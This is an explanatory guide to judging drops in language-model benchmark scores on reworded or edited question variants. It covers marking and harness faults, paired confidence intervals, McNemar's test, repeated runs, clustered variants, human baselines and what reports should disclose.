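Suppose the program finds 40 kinds of failure, people find 25, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. Together they have found 55, so about 45 remain. The formula assumes that people are no more likely to find a failure the program found than one it missed. In practice, both tend to find the obvious failures first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

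## Judging what a drop in score shows

A search for failures ends with a list of questions, while most of the other tests end with two scores, one for the original questions and one for the variants. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals and 80% on the variants. It may have recalled some of the original answers, but the gap could also come from a mistake in the answer key, harder variants, a change in the software or chance. An evaluator can work through these possibilities in order:

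1. Read a sample of the failed replies, and rule out faults in the questions, the software and the marking.
2. Pair each variant with its original, and calculate the drop and its margin of error.
3. Repeat the runs to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
4. Allow for variants that share an original.
5. Give the same variants to people.
6. Compare the pattern of results with what each explanation predicts.

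### Faults to rule out first

| Fault | How it shows in the data | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer | Ask two people to solve the question without the key |
| Ambiguous question | The wrong answers follow a second sensible reading | Ask people how they read it, and recalculate the drop without disputed questions |
| Refusals | Replies make no attempt, often under one type of change | Count them separately, and also score only the attempted questions |
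| Length limit | Replies stop mid-sentence, mostly on long problems | Raise the limit and rerun those questions |
| Answer-extraction error | The reply contains the right answer, but the software recorded another or none | Read 50 replies marked wrong and 50 marked right |
| Judge-model error | The judge and human markers disagree, more often on one version | Have people mark a sample from each version |
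| Harness difference | The score on the originals differs from an earlier run | Run both versions together with the same harness, settings and provider |

A wrong answer key can create a drop in score when someone edits a question and forgets to update its answer. If the original key is wrong and the variant repeats the mistake, the error can lower both scores without creating a drop. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits in which correcting ambiguous questions and wrong keys changed models' scores and even their ranking.

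A drop in score can come largely from refusals, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, or from empty replies. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in their prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply and many of its replies were empty, which the score alone would not distinguish from arithmetic mistakes. The researchers suggest that the model couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

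The rules for extracting answers from replies are often crude. The software used by Długosz and colleagues looked for a number after "The final answer is" and otherwise took the last number in the reply. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* always used the last number. If a model answers the tank problem with "12 minutes, because 12 × 5 = 60", the last-number rule records 60. A variant that led the model to end with a check like this would lower its score even if its answers were still correct.

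Marking errors do the most harm when they affect one version more than the other. Suppose a model is right on 80% of both the originals and the variants. The judge model never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 2% of right answers to the originals and 10% of right answers to the variants. The model then scores 78.4% on the originals and 72% on the variants, a drop of 6.4 points that comes entirely from the marking. This could happen if the judge had memorised the original answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same graders for all outputs and checking automated marks against human ones on a representative sample. To detect a difference in marking between the versions, the sample has to include both.

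#### How far the harness can move a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measures some of these effects. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The settings mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, a simpler test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort, scored between 74% and 80% under different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). The test has only 198 questions, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

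Which company runs a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with two providers and below 40% with two others. Epoch AI found that some providers returned errors when they received too many requests, sent empty or shortened replies, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted technical errors that persisted after up to three retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published scores.

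One fault it found could undermine any comparison of reasoning modes. When requests for gpt-oss went through an intermediary to Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning setting got lost, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator can catch this by checking that replies at high effort use more tokens than those at low effort.

None of this biases the drop if it affects both versions equally. But if the original score comes from a developer's announcement and the variant score from the evaluator's own run, the drop also includes the effects of any differences between the two set-ups.

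### A paired example

In this invented example, a model has answered 200 questions in both versions, and the evaluator has ruled out the faults above.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The model scores 180/200, or 90%, on the originals and 160/200, or 80%, on the variants. To find the margin of error, the evaluator gives each question a difference of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 if nothing changed:

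average difference = (30 − 10) / 200 = 0.10

variance = (30 + 10) / 200 − 0.10² = 0.19

standard error = √(0.19 / 200) = 0.031

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.031 = 0.04 to 0.16

The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if the evaluator drew another 200 questions of the same kind. The score drops by 10 points, with an interval of about 4 to 16.

An evaluator who treated the scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would calculate a standard error for each and combine them:

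√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.035

The unpaired calculation gives a wider interval, from 3.1 to 16.9 points, because it ignores the link between the two versions of each question. Questions that are easy for the model in one version tend to be easy in the other. If the two results were unrelated, the model would get about 0.9 × 0.8 × 200 = 144 questions right in both versions, but it got 150. The paired calculation removes this shared variation in difficulty.

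Pairing narrows the interval only slightly here because 40 answers changed. If 20 answers had changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the scores would still be 90% and 80%, but the paired interval would be 5.8 to 14.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired calculations wherever feasible. Someone who has only the two totals has to use the wider, unpaired interval.

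#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether the edit made any difference at all, using only the questions whose result changed. If the edit had no effect, each of those 40 questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

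Here that is (20 − 1)² / 40, or 9.0, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.003. An edit with no effect would produce a split this uneven in about 3 tests out of 1,000.

Subtracting 1 corrects for small numbers. Without it, the result here would be 10.0. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) leaves out this correction and also reports the ratio *b*/*c*, which is 3 here because the model lost three questions for every one it gained. When fewer than 25 questions change, *MRI-Eval* (2026) instead calculates the coin-toss probability exactly.

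The test doesn't measure the size of the drop. If the same 30 losses and 10 gains came from 2,000 questions, the *p*-value would be unchanged, but the drop would be only 1 point. A report therefore needs the interval as well.

### Repeated runs

Some of the 40 changed answers might have changed without any edit, since a model's answers can vary between runs even when its score barely changes. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that, in one group of 18 flawed items, Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected nine on the first run and eight on the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

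In the invented example, suppose the model has an even chance of solving each of 40 questions and always gives the same result on the rest. Two runs on the original questions would differ on about 20 of them, with roughly ten losses and ten gains. This random variation makes the drop harder to measure, but it doesn't create a drop on average unless the evaluator kept only questions the model had once got right.

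The simplest check is to run the original questions twice and make the same table from the two runs. If the evaluator's method finds a drop between them, something is wrong with the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind, in which the true effect is known to be zero.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the random part of the error. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each,

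standard error² = (variance between questions + variance between answers to one question / *K*) / *n*

Miller calculates how much the total variance falls when a model answers each question several times, on a test where its chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

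Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, random variation in the models' answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two typical models with scores near 50% have to differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question or averaging several answers to each question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

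The evaluator should average the answers to each question before calculating the confidence interval. Counting five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 separate results would make the interval too narrow. Lowering the temperature to stop the answers varying isn't a good substitute for averaging. At temperature zero, a question the model would get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and one it would get right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. The uncertainty then comes from which questions were in the test, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

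The right width for the interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Its *New Report*, a summary published in February 2026, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. The interval of 4 to 16 points in the example applies to all similar questions, which are usually what matters in a test for recall.

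### Variants that share an original

The example treats the 200 questions as independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator wrote ten variants of each of 20 originals. If the model has memorised one original, it may fail all ten of its variants for the same reason, so the 200 results contain less information than they appear to. A standard approximation is

variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

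where *m* is the number of variants per original and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and the standard error almost doubles. The interval for the 10-point drop then runs from about −2 to 22, so the evaluator can no longer rule out that there was no drop.

Miller found effects of this size in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for shared passages. On MGSM, which translates the same arithmetic problems into several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

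An evaluator can avoid estimating *r* by resampling:

1. Draw 20 originals at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the variants of the ones drawn, and calculate the drop.
3. Do this 2,000 times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Długosz and colleagues did this with the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Even a model's answers to many versions of those problems give little evidence of how it would handle others. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

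Testing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. If an edit affects none of 20 models, the chance that at least one still shows a drop with *p* below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the 20 *p*-values to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next smallest to be below 0.05/19, and so on. The 0.003 from the invented example would miss the first threshold, although it looks convincing for one model. Długosz and colleagues counted eight affected models among their 20 without such a correction. Chance would produce about one, so it is unlikely to explain all eight. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, also concludes, from six models and 1,497 questions, that claims about which model ranks higher need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

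### Average and worst-case accuracy

When each question has several variants, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the results. Average accuracy estimates how often a user will get a right answer if all the wordings are equally likely. Worst-case accuracy matters more if the user can't choose the wording, or if one failure would have serious consequences.

"Worst case" can mean the score on the hardest version of the whole test, or the share of questions that the model gets right in every version. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of ten versions of a test. If it always fails the same questions, it has a stable weakness, and the share it gets right in all ten versions is 90%. If its failures are scattered at random, it can fail almost any question, and that share is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

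Worst-case scores fall as the evaluator tries more changes. When Romanou and colleagues applied their changes in pairs to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than any single change did. Worst-case scores also fall by chance alone, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually an unlucky one. The evaluator can correct for this by using one run to find the worst version and a fresh run to measure it.

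The choice can also affect which model looks best. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models that Romanou and colleagues tested in 63% of cases.

### Giving the same variants to people

Even a precisely measured drop in score could mean only that the variants are harder. The people who wrote the variants are poor judges of their difficulty. NIST compared GPQA-Diamond writers' difficulty ratings with the results of 22 models and found only a weak relationship. The evaluator therefore needs to have people take the test to measure how hard it is for them.

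People remember questions, so nobody should see both versions of the same one. The evaluator can give each person a random half of the questions as originals and the other half as variants, with the same instructions and time limit for both, and then compare the drop in people's scores with the drop in the model's.

If people do as well on the variants as on the originals, the variants are probably fair, and the evaluator can look for a cause in the model. In the riddle study, people did better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, which supports this kind of conclusion. The cause may still be something other than recall, such as misspelled words that break into unusual fragments.

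If people's scores fall as much as the model's, extra difficulty or unclear wording is enough to explain the drop. The model may still have recalled some answers, but the drop isn't evidence that it did. If people also give the old answer, the edit may be easy to overlook. The model is still wrong, but its error doesn't indicate a weakness that people lack.

A small human sample often can't show whether the model was affected more than people were. Suppose people's scores fall by 4 points, with a standard error of 3, and the model's fall by 10, with a standard error of 3.1. The model's extra drop is 6 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(3² + 3.1²), or 4.3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluator would need more people, and probably more questions, to show that the model was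 affected more.

### From the pattern to a conclusion

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| A similar drop on all questions, with varied wrong answers | The variants are harder or less clear, or the model is sensitive to the change | People's scores on the variants, and whether the harness changed |
| A drop only on questions the model has probably seen | Contamination raised the original score | Whether the seen questions differ in age, subject or difficulty |
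| Many remembered-answer errors | The model recalls the old answer or method | Whether it makes the same error on an unfamiliar question of the same form |
| A drop on answer-changing variants only | The model recalls a method without checking that it fits | Whether the new method is harder |
| A drop that people share | The questions explain it | Whether the model's drop is clearly larger |
| No drop, with a narrow interval | The model doesn't depend on what the edit removed | Whether the variants resemble training material |

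For the second pattern, the evaluator has to compare the two drops directly. Suppose 100 of the 200 questions in the invented example have copies online. The model loses 24 of these and gains 6, a drop of 18 points. Of the other 100, it loses 6 and gains 4, a drop of 2 points. The difference between the drops is 16 points, with an interval of about 4 to 28, which is reasonable evidence that exposure matters. Showing that the first drop is significant and the second isn't wouldn't be enough, because that can happen even when the two drops are nearly equal.

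A drop in score can also have more than one cause. A model may give the old answer to 10 variants because it memorised the original answers, and fail another 20 because the arithmetic is harder. The evaluator should then count each type of error instead of choosing one explanation for the whole drop.

### Why no drop does not prove adaptation

A test may show no clear drop only because it has too few questions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in their original and edited forms, and the edits turn 12 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Its score falls by 1 percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −3.6 to 5.6 points. Anyone who wants to claim that the edit made no difference should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 5 points, this result would not support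 the claim, because the interval extends to 5.6.

Even a very precise result doesn't rule out that the variants resemble what the model trained on. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from learned associations, which still work when a question is reworded. One of their examples is a common-sense question: Sammy wanted to go where the people were, so where might he go? The right option is "populated areas", which a model can find just from the ordinary link between "people" and "populated". Paraphrasing keeps that link, so the score should stay about the same whether or not the model considers what Sammy wants. An edit such as "Sammy wanted to get away from people" would be more informative, because the right answer would change to "the desert", which is also among the options.

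New numbers have the same limitation, because one stored method can solve every version. Published variants can also end up in training data. GSM-Symbolic's questions have been public since 2024, so a recent model that shows no drop on them may have trained on them or close copies.

A series of edits that move further from familiar problems, like the successive leaks in the tank, shows how far the result extends. If accuracy drops sharply once the method has to change, the system probably earned its earlier scores by recalling a method. Each step at which accuracy holds makes recall a less likely explanation.

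### What a report should disclose

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test, recalculate the drop and look for other explanations. This requires:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the provider, and the reasoning setting, with evidence that the setting took effect;
- the harness, full prompts, temperature, tools, length limit and number of retries;
- how the evaluator made the variants, who checked them, and how many they discarded and why;
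- the number of questions, the number of originals behind them and the number of runs;
- the four counts in the paired table, with the drop and its interval;
- separate counts of refusals, empty or shortened replies, technical errors and remembered-answer errors;
- the extraction rule or judge model, and how often it agreed with people on each version;
- all the models and changes tried, including those that showed no effect;
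- every change to the procedure after the first results, with the reason and its effect on the score, as NAAIMES recommends.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Evaluators who follow it and use a human baseline should report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications those people had, and any important differences between the people's test and the model's.

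Missing questions need an explanation too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. Depending on how a model would have done on the other 23, its score on the full set could fall anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide.

The result for every question is the most useful thing to publish, because others can then pair and group the data themselves. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with the raw scores of all 19 models tested, so readers can recalculate its figures without running a model. If the test set is private, publishing the questions as well would spoil it. The evaluator can instead release the results under code numbers that show which variants share an original, and publish a few sample questions that they then stop using.
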